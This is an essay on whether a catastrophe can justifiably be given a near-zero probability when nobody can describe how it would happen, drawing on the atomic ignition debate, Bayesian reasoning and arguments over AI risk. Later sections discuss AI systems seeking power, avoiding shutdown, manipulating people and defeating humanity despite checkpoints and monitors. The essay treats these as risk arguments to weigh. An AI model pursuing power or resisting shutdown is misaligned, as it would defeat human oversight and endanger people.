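# Can a near-zero probability of catastrophe be justified when no mechanism is offered?

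## What it means to call a catastrophe's probability near zero

A global catastrophe is an event that could kill a large part of humanity or bring down civilisation, such as a large asteroid impact, a pandemic or a nuclear war. Researchers try to estimate how probable these events are, and after long study they have found some to be extremely improbable. Other people call a catastrophe's probability negligible because nobody has explained how it would happen. They have made this argument about particle colliders, new diseases and artificial intelligence.

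In the simplest form of the argument, one person says that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance because nobody can say how it would happen, and another asks how they arrived at that number.

Physicists have had a similar discussion about the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful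 calculation would produce such a figure. The wartime physicists' technical analysis gives reasons why the reaction would die out, but it contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Hans Bethe, who had headed the project's theoretical division, wrote in a letter of the 1970s: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent later asked him about Compton's figure, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

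Bethe also maintained that Buck had misunderstood Compton, though Kent found no sign that Compton ever corrected her. If she reported him accurately, two leaders of the same project disagreed about the probability of a hazard for which nobody had a workable mechanism. Compton put it at nearly three in a million, and Bethe put it at zero.

### Mechanisms, scenarios and general reasons for concern

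A mechanism is a causal route by which the catastrophe could come about, stated well enough to check. Teller offered one in which two nitrogen nuclei collide, become carbon and oxygen, and release enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei do the same. A scenario is a story in which a mechanism plays out through particular actors and steps. A general reason for concern is an argument that some unspecified route to catastrophe probably exists.

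The risk of a house fire can be described with a mechanism, a scenario or a general reason for concern. "A worn cable could overheat and light the insulation" describes a mechanism, which an electrician can check. "On a cold night in January the tenant will plug a heater into the kitchen extension lead and fall asleep" begins a scenario. "The house is eighty years old and nobody has ever inspected the wiring" gives a general reason for concern. The owner can show that the January scenario is very improbable because it requires the heater, the extension lead and the sleeping tenant all at once, but the house could still be quite likely to burn.

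*Why* this holds is a matter of simple addition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets it out for artificial intelligence. Let C be one specified catastrophe and E the set of outcomes that would count as existential. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Showing that C is nearly impossible makes the first term tiny but doesn't tell us the size of the second, which we can drop only by assuming it is zero. General reasons for concern are meant to show that the second term is above zero, but they are hard to test. An inspector can rule out a fault in the cable, but it is much harder to say what would rule out a worry that names no particular fault.

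### Three things "no mechanism" can mean

Sometimes calling a catastrophe's probability near zero means only that nobody has looked for the danger, which is no evidence that the probability is low. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a drug that nobody has tested for harmful side effects. The lack of reported harm does not count even slightly in the drug's favour, because people who don't look for harm will find none whether or not it exists. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008) likewise does not count an expedition's failure to find fossils as evidence if its truck broke down on the way to the dig.

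When specialists actually search for a mechanism for catastrophe and fail to find one, their failure is some evidence that none exists. How much depends on the search's detection power, meaning the chance that it would have found a mechanism if one existed. A search for bear tracks in fresh snow around a cabin has high detection power, while a search of the fossil record can have much less. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer gives the example of the coelacanth, a fish that palaeontologists believed extinct since the Cretaceous because its fossils stopped there, until a live one was caught off South Africa in 1938. Detection power can also be hard to estimate. Strevens points out that the chance of missing a fossil depends on how the animal lived, how its remains might have fossilized and whether they lie where anyone will dig, and that scientists can reasonably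 disagree about each of these.

"No mechanism" can also mean that known science rules out every proposed route to the catastrophe. According to Kent, closer analysis may show that a route contradicts well-established physical principles, or the route may imply effects that people would almost certainly have seen by now but haven't. The case against atmospheric ignition is of the first type. The 1946 report found that, however hot a patch of air becomes, it loses more energy through radiation than the fusion reactions supply, so the fire goes out.

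Refuting every proposed route to catastrophe is usually much stronger evidence than a failed search for one, but there may be routes that nobody has proposed. The ignition analysis left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than those it covered, and it recommended further work. An argument from a general principle, such as the balance of energy gained and lost, also covers routes that nobody has thought of, which separate refutations do not.

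The ignition worry passed through all these conditions in a few years. In an interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller's question caused great excitement, that he himself found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that Emil Konopinski later settled the question with much better calculations. Bethe added that Compton never saw either set of calculations. So at the time of the first test, "nobody knows how it could happen" would have been a much weaker claim from Compton than from Bethe.

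### Probability as degree of belief

The probability of a die roll or an insurance claim can be a frequency, meaning how often the event happens over many trials. Nobody can repeat the first atomic test a million times to count how often it ignites the atmosphere, so it is hard to say whether three in a million was correct. Most work on such risks therefore treats probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what they know.

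Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, gives a precise meaning to a person's probability for an event by comparing two gambles for the same prize. The person wins the first by drawing a white ball at random from an urn with *a* white balls and *b* black ones, and wins the second if the event happens. If they don't care which gamble they take, their probability for the event is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million is therefore committed to treating it like drawing the only white ball from an urn with 999,999 black ones. This ignores the problem that a winner might not be able to collect the prize after a catastrophe. Many people who say "one in a million" have probably never considered whether they would feel differently about one white ball in ten thousand.

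Degrees of belief should change as evidence comes in. The probability of a hypothesis H before an observation O is the prior; the probability after taking O into account is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O).

The posterior probability of a hypothesis H after an observation O is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of O if H is true, divided by the overall probability of O. If H is "a route to catastrophe exists" and O is "a careful search found none", the posterior is lower than the prior, because a careful search is less likely to find no route if one exists.

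Bayes' theorem does not supply the prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, some philosophers accept any prior that is consistent with the person's other beliefs, while others also require an even spread over the possibilities unless there is reason to favour some. In much of science the choice matters little, because people with different priors reach similar conclusions as data accumulate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that evidence about human extinction is sparse, which leaves the prior with far more influence than usual. Two people can agree on everything about a failed search and still end up with probabilities a factor of a thousand apart because their priors differed by that much.

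We can check a person's probabilities by their calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency of the events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. This check works well for weather and elections. But for one-in-a-million events, telling a good forecaster from one who is ten times too confident would take several million separate forecasts, and nobody has made that many about catastrophes.

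### How small is near zero, and why it is not zero

Here "near zero" means a probability below about 1 in 10,000 over the period in question. For comparison, a fair coin has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of landing heads 14 times in a row, and the National Weather Service estimates that a person in the United States has about a 1 in 15,300 chance of being struck by lightning over an 80-year life.

| Odds | Percentage | Something about as likely |
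|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 0.4% | Eight heads in a row |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Between 13 and 14 heads in a row |
| 1 in 15,300 | 0.0065% | Lightning striking a person at some point in an 80-year life |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | Twenty heads in a row |
| 1 in 1,222,000 | 0.00008% | Lightning striking a person in a given year |

A figure such as 0.4% is forty times the threshold for near zero. A probability also needs a stated period, as the two lightning rows show. A steady chance of one in a million per year adds up to roughly 1 in 10,000 over a century, which is right at the threshold. A risk near zero can still be unacceptable. Kent calculates that a 1 in 50 million upper bound on the chance of a collider destroying the Earth, which some physicists had offered as ample reassurance, still allows up to 120 expected deaths.

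A probability of zero differs in kind from one near zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by other factors, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Lindley illustrates this with a scientist who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like fair coin tosses. After a hundred zeros in a row, that scientist still puts the chance that the next digit is a one at a half. If the prior is instead one in a million, an observation a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises the probability to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to about even odds.

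Lindley therefore proposed what he called Cromwell's rule, that no possibility should have a probability of exactly zero. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to 1650, when Oliver Cromwell, camped outside Edinburgh, appealed to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley exempted matters of logic. For example, a long enough calculation can establish the millionth digit of pi, and every other value then has a probability of zero.

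Philosophers have objected to strict versions of the rule. Suppose someone spreads their belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from never landing heads to always landing heads. They then give zero probability to a bias of exactly one half, because it is one point among infinitely many, yet they seem to have made no mistake. This objection has little force when the rule is applied to catastrophe forecasts, because Lindley stated the rule for quantities with a finite number of possible values, and a catastrophe either happens or does not.

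Taken strictly, the rule excludes Bethe's "simply impossible", because that claim rested on physics and not on logic alone. But he could have said one in a trillion trillion without breaking the rule. It forbids zero but sets no limit on how close to zero a person may go, so it cannot settle whether the lack of a mechanism justifies a probability of one in a million.

### Where a tiny number can come from

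There are several respectable ways to arrive at a probability as small as one in a million. Beard and his co-authors reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. The methods that matter most for very small probabilities are a long record of past events, a physical model, a tree of possible failures, and judgement.

A long record gives a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened per trial or per year. Researchers have used base rates to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. A record can also set an upper limit on the chance of something that has never happened. Before a heavy-ion collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing comparable collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years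 without destroying it. Kent reports that their upper limits on the risk over ten years of running ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 billion, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. Kent thought it important to distinguish these limits from estimates. The true risk could be anywhere below them.

A physical model, such as the ignition analysis, works from theory. It can make an outcome look almost impossible, but the result is only as good as the theory and arithmetic behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning (argument failure) can be far larger than the tiny probability the reasoning produces.

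Engineers who lack a long record often build a tree. They list the events that could start an accident, follow the branches, and multiply the probabilities along each one. The product quickly becomes tiny. Four steps at 1 in 32 each give about one in a million, but if each step is really 1 in 10, the answer is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times larger. Beard and his co-authors describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple chain of events, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Trees can also miss branches. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) found that predicted losses for nuclear plants fell well short of those in the historical record. Sornette and his colleagues note that such analyses handle failures that spread from one part of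 a system to another badly.

That leaves judgement, and Compton's figure belongs here if Bethe was right about it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know the subject. Some researchers also recruit superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part in its four stages of forecasting and debate. Most of the figures people quote for an AI catastrophe come from less systematic methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at such a figure, and that each reflects an individual's own view of timelines, technical difficulty and governance.

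### Five views

Disagreements about near-zero probabilities are mostly about which of these sources to trust when nobody can offer a mechanism. Some people hold that a risk deserves almost no probability until someone states a mechanism that survives checking. Others reply that the lack of a scenario is little evidence about the risk, because a general reason for concern can be sound even when nobody can foresee how the catastrophe would happen. Others would ignore scenarios and use base rates, or rely on experts and on forecasters with a proven record of calibration. Some would give no number at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, records two speakers who hold that a valid probability needs both past occurrences and a known mechanism, so nobody can properly assign any probability to an AI catastrophe, including one near zero.

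## The view that a risk without a mechanism deserves almost no probability

On this view, any imagined catastrophe starts with a probability close to zero, and anyone who wants a higher figure has to explain how the catastrophe would happen. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a personal blog post, says that before calling something an existential risk, a person must be able to state the dangers directly and show that their probability is not negligible. The blogger thinks that nuclear war and climate change meet this standard and that AI does not.

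In daily life, most people dismiss risks that have no apparent mechanism. For example, they don't check the fridge for explosives before opening it. But it isn't obvious why the lack of a mechanism should mean a probability of one in a million rather than one in fifty.

### Too many possible catastrophes

One defence of the rule starts from prior probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, in *Privileging The Hypothesis*, imagine a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints or witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it, but the detective has no more reason to name him than anyone else in town. Privileging the hypothesis means singling out one possibility for attention without enough evidence to justify it. Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone,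 so a person can accept the principle without being a sceptic about AI risk.

The principle rests on the fact that if no two hypotheses can be true together, their probabilities add up to at most one. At most 100 of them can then have a probability of 1% or more, and at most 10,000 can reach 1 in 10,000, the threshold for "near zero" here. One could write a million stories about how civilisation ends, no two of them compatible, and at least 990,000 would fall below that threshold. Raising one of them from one in a million to even odds takes very strong evidence. Telling the story provides no evidence, though a mechanism that survives checking might provide some.

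The philosopher David Thorstad applies this reasoning to claims about the far future in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He invents a "time of carols", in which somebody ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10^-100, because it is implausible to begin with and nobody has offered evidence for it. His target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is unusually high now but will soon fall and stay low. In the versions behind the largest estimates of the future's value, the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays there for a million years or more. Thorstad objects that people give this combination of claims a 1% chance without arguing for it.

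The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied under the essay that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that the carols story is far less credible than the time of perils. Thorstad agrees that the stories have to be judged by their comparative plausibility. The arithmetic can't replace that judgment, because it shows that most of the rival stories must be improbable without showing which ones.

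Giving each story a tiny probability also doesn't limit the total probability of catastrophe. The chance that Snodgrass is the murderer is one in a million, but the chance that somebody murdered the victim is close to one, because the police have a body with a stab wound. A million stories at one in a million each could add up to near certainty, while a million stories at one in a trillion each add up to one in a million. We need evidence about the whole class of stories to choose between these totals, just as the body is evidence about the whole town.

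The argument from priors works well against one arbitrary story, such as a particular AI company's model releasing a particular virus in a particular year. It is much weaker against a claim like "this new technology will do some serious harm", because the only alternative is that it won't. The sceptic can fairly answthat being broad does not make a claim probable, since "some catastrophe will begin with a dropped pencil" is also broad but still unlikely.

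### The dropped pencil

Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil to answer an objection to their warning about flawed risk calculations. If any safety argument might contain a mistake, nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so their reasoning might seem to forbid everything. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so it seems just as likely that not dropping it would cause the catastrophe. The expected losses therefore balance, and the risk gives us no reason to avoid dropping the pencil.

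Let *p*₁ be the probability of disaster if we act and *p*₀ the probability if we don't. When the disaster would be equally bad either way, the risk counts against acting only if *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. The symmetry argument implies that the two are equal, but it doesn't limit how high they are. During a nuclear crisis, both might be one in ten. We can therefore ignore the pencil when we decide what to do, but we can't conclude from the argument that disaster is improbable.

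In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2005) works out in more detail when the unforeseen risks of acting and of not acting balance. He considers a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. Building it might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and we have no reason to think either chain more probable. He then imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Suppose biologists have answered every specific worry about erosion, disease and so on. Hansson thinks a person could still rationally refuse to release the worm for fear of harms nobody has thought of, because releasing it involves far more uncertainty than leaving the old worm alone.

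Hansson treats this kind of asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient for taking unknown dangers seriously. He also considers whether the thing is new, whether its effects have known limits in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem or the atmosphere, that might never recover. The worm gives reason for concern on all three. The bridge is not especially new, and even if it were, it would still fail the asymmetry condition.

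Suppose someone puts the chance of a collapse in soil fertility this century at 1 in 100,000 with the old worm and 1 in 1,000 with the new one. They have no mechanism, but they give a higher figure for the new worm because it is a new organism that will spread everywhere and can't be recalled. The figures are invented. Hansson's criteria would not produce them, since he offers the criteria as informal aids to judgement and doubts that probability calculus can solve the problem. But any difference between the two probabilities breaks the symmetry, and a general reason to expect harm from one option and not from the other can create such a difference without anyone naming a mechanism.

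Evidence can still justify a near-zero probability. In Hansson's example, a comparison with cosmic rays showed that the collisions in particle colliders weren't really new. That is a much better reason not to worry than the lack of a proposed mechanism.

Hansson also gives a case where taking a far-fetched danger seriously would have done harm. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning against the production of polywater, a supposed polymer form of water that might destroy all life by converting ordinary water into more of itself. Researchers soon showed that polywater doesn't exist. Had chemists obeyed the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and we might still believe in polywater. Sceptics could cite this as a lesson about alarmism, but it doesn't support demanding a mechanism, because the letter described one quite clearly.

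### Mere possibilities

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for a kind of argument that irritates sceptics. Someone reasons that A can lead to B, that B would be terrible, and that we should therefore not do A. His examples come from the debate over nanotechnology, where critics warned of mind control and self-replicating machines while enthusiasts promised cheap energy and cures for major diseases. People can make an unlimited number of these arguments, for and against almost anything.

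Hansson thinks we should still take some such risks seriously. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to believe it is loaded.

Hansson proposes two tests to separate cases like the pistol from cases like the bridge. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The second is to ask whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the supposed cause. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but the same goes for almost any useful new technology, so it is a poor reason to stop nanotechnology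 in particular.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger for fun could bring no benefit as important as the man's life, and he is in no comparable danger if he puts the pistol down. A sceptic who wants to set aside a vague fear has to show that it fails one of the same tests. Thorstad makes a related point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply by naming other gods who would punish that belief. Thorstad doubts that either side can win by naming more gods, and thinks that any good answer will have to compare how likely the gods are. If he is right, opposite possibilities don't cancel merely because we can think of both.

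### The burden of proof

Sceptics often say that whoever claims a danger exists has to prove it. Scientists work this way, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, defends the practice because it keeps researchers from pursuing every false lead and makes accepted knowledge reliable enough to use. But he thinks decisions about danger need a different standard. A factory owner may be wise to stop using a chemical that early studies suggest is harmful, even if the evidence is still too weak for the claim to belong in a textbook.

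He gives the example of a man who opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. Someone then points it at the man's head and asks to pull the trigger. The man can reasonably refuse, although he has learned nothing new about the gun, because he could now die if he is wrong.

This suggests that a burden of proof is a rule about what to accept or do, and doesn't produce a probability. When someone fails to prove a danger, their listeners go back to whatever probability they held before, which might be one in a billion for one listener and one in ten for another. To conclude from the lack of proof that the chance is one in a million, the sceptic also needs a low prior.

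Thorstad's essays on existential risk combine the two. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines two estimates by Toby Ord, who helped devise the pencil argument. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Thorstad remarks that he has "had a hard time" getting effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, to tell him directly what the biological threat is supposed to be. He reviews Ord's evidence on laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and home biology, and finds facts that both sides accept but little argument that any of it could end civilisation. He notes that a thousand-page report on risky virus research for the US government modelled at most 80 million deaths.

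Thorstad wants a solid argument even for the 1 in 10,000, since he thinks most events carry a far smaller existential risk, such as 10^-10, 10^-20 or 10^-50. He doubts anyone believes that 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would include one existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that we should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics and ask how many would kill more than half of the people they infected. The commenter's argument is stronger, because COVID-19 is only one of the many natural pandemics that could occur.

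Thorstad also offers positive evidence for a low probability, which would count even if someone had described a mechanism. He points out that the fossil record contains only one confirmed extinction of a mammal through disease, a rat on Christmas Island, and he cites biosecurity experts who doubt that terrorists could build anything close to a civilisation-ending weapon.

Thorstad has since taken the same position on AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this doesn't show an AI system would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

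Thorstad also considers a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that in their model, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. He replies that we learn little about how a particular trained system will behave by counting possible values. A person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her isn't more dangerous just because the bad options outnumber the good one. That seems right, and we likewise can't work out how probable different futures are just by counting the catastrophes we can imagine.

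Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. A reader could agree with every step of his case and still think there is a 5% chance that they would. Chappell (2026) complains in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that he usually can't tell whether other philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think its probability is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk. He finds both positions unreasonable.

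### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a different reason for discounting stories of AI catastrophe in The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a 2023 essay republished from his blog. He argued that most living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes much of the rest in his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen writes that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow, and that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

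Cowen makes a good point that it is easier to describe how something breaks than how a changed society would hold together, so people tend to get more pessimistic the longer they talk about an uncertain future. If so, a vivid scenario of catastrophe is weaker evidence than it feels.

Alexander thinks Cowen commits the "safe uncertainty fallacy", reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might all be long dead. If we list a hundred possibilities and "they kill everyone" is one of them, we can't conclude that its chance is 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally specific or equally likely. Otherwise, we could halve the chance just by thinking of another hundred harmless reasons for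 the visit.

Cowen might mean instead that humanity has survived every earlier invention. Alexander answers that this depends on which past cases we count. Or Cowen might mean that we should assign zero probability to an unproven danger. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when, by his account, doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people, because nobody had yet done a study.

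Alexander's rule for complete uncertainty also goes too far. He says that if we know nothing about a statement ("are bloxors greeblic?"), we should give it a probability of 50%. But suppose that bloxors might be greeblic, plomic or zandic and can be only one of these. We know nothing about any of the three statements, and they can't all have a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of 50% or of one in a million. Alexander put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%, a figure he said he had reached by thinking about the question a lot. He asked Cowen for a number too, since "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%.

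In the EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen argued that people who fear AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. If long arguments about the future only create an "illusion of predictability", as he wrote in the essay, it is hard to see what would convince him. A formal model might help, because other people could change its assumptions and see how the result changes. But Hansson counts novelty as a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, and that reason applies to AI if it is as new and unpredictable as Cowen says.

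### Extinction routes and checkpoints

Other sceptics have gone through the possible routes to an AI catastrophe one at a time. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors, who work at Google and at universities in Montreal, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to a May 2023 statement in which leading AI researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The article calls extinction by a rogue superintelligent AI "extremely unlikely" but not impossible, and gives no number.

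They reason from past extinctions. When one species causes another's extinction, they write, it competes for resources, hunts or over-consumes the other, or changes the environment the other depends on. They argue that current AI can do none of these things on its own, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is up to us. They add that a superintelligent system would presumably see that it needs people and try to preserve them.

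This is better evidence than saying that nobody can think of a route, because Richards and colleagues name routes and explain what blocks each one. But the obstacles they describe are present conditions. Richards and colleagues concede that if people fully automated mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them. They also consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose fighting the scams and misinformation that already exist, which may be sensible policy but doesn't show that such manipulation would fail.

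Richards and colleagues' estimate therefore depends heavily on what they call checkpoints. The path to full automation would be long, and people could intervene at each major step. They could also raise the alarm if governments began building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, treat the checkpoint argument as one of the main popular arguments against the risk. For it to support a near-zero probability, people must recognise a checkpoint and be willing to stop there, even if stopping is expensive and their competitors carry on. Richards and colleagues give reasons to expect the warning, but much less reason to be nearly certain that people would act on it.

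They compare AI to a large asteroid strike, another low-probability danger on which society spends little money. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate that the chance of such a strike is roughly one in a billion per year. Nothing in the case against rogue AI supports a comparable estimate, and a reader convinced that a rogue AI catastrophe is "extremely unlikely" could still put its probability at one in 200 or one in a billion.

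## The view that a missing scenario says little about the risk

Richards and colleagues listed the routes to extinction they could identify and explained the obstacles to each. Their opponents can accept these explanations and still think that most of the risk remains, just as an old house with uninspected wiring remains a fire risk even if nobody has found a fault. On this view, the probability of a catastrophe should depend mainly on general reasons for concern and shouldn't fall much just because nobody can describe how it would happen.

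### Predicting a loss without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, make a well-known version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than humanity with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They don't claim to know the details, but they think some outcomes can be predicted without them. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will be drawn, but anyone can predict that the player won't win.

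The result of a lottery ticket is easy to predict because nearly every ticket loses. Chess is closer to the book's case of superintelligence, because one side is trying to bring about a particular result. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat them.

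Yudkowsky explained what this prediction depends on in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, since for either one he could only guess the move that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is stronger amounts to a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. He can predict this because he knows what Kasparov wants and thinks Kasparov is good enough to get it. Similarly, a passenger can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing any of the turns the driver will take. A commenter on the essay added that we can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without predicting when the heating will come on.

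To judge the risk without a scenario, we need to know the opponent's goal and how able it is to reach it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will end up with strange goals that leave little use for people, because companies grow them through training instead of designing them. On ability, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligent system could draw on science that humans haven't discovered, think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. The cavalry officers could not have described a guided missile, but if they had known that the enemy came from two centuries in the future, they would have been right to expect defeat.

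Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, objects that chess is a poor model for the world. Both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. The reviewer argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The reviewer also thinks people could get help from other AI systems, just as a person can avoid humiliation at chess by running their own copy of the program and playing its moves. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes a similar point about starting resources in the strategy game StarCraft, where a small change in them could leave a superintelligent player unable to beat a mediocre one.

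Chess players also have a very long record of stronger players beating weaker ones. The Elo rating system turns that record into forecasts. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 1 in 11 chance. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal uses ratings to put his own chances at 1 in 500 against a master and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, though he says the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. He reaches this near-zero probability without describing how the game would go, but he relies on ratings drawn from a great many games, and there is no such record of contests between humanity and something smarter.

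These objections affect how confident we should be that an AI would want to fight and would be strong enough to win. The basic point still holds that we can foresee a result without foreseeing how it will come about. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a very capable AI's goals would conflict with ours, and a 20% chance that it would win if they did. They should put the chance of defeat at 10%, even if they can't describe any step of the conflict. Someone convinced by Thorstad's objections to power-seeking would choose a much lower first number.

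Kraus doubts that anyone can be sure of either number. He points out that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that cheap AI monitors or billions of other AI agents could obstruct a rogue system. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls that claim premature, but he also thinks it is much too early for sceptics to conclude that they were right.

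### Theories that nobody had thought of

The chess argument is about an opponent who can think of more than we can. But people often overlook possibilities even when nobody is working against them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford based an argument about science on this tendency in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

*What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes Stanford's "problem of unconceived alternatives" in two steps. Stanford first claims that scientists have typically failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the day at least as well as the ones they believed. He then infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. An older argument, the pessimistic induction, says that since most past theories turned out to be false, ours probably will too. Stanford's version is more useful here because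 it is about what scientists are able to think of, as is the claim that "nobody can say how it would happen".

One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Darwin suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Biologists later adopted that idea, and it would have explained much of the evidence Darwin had.

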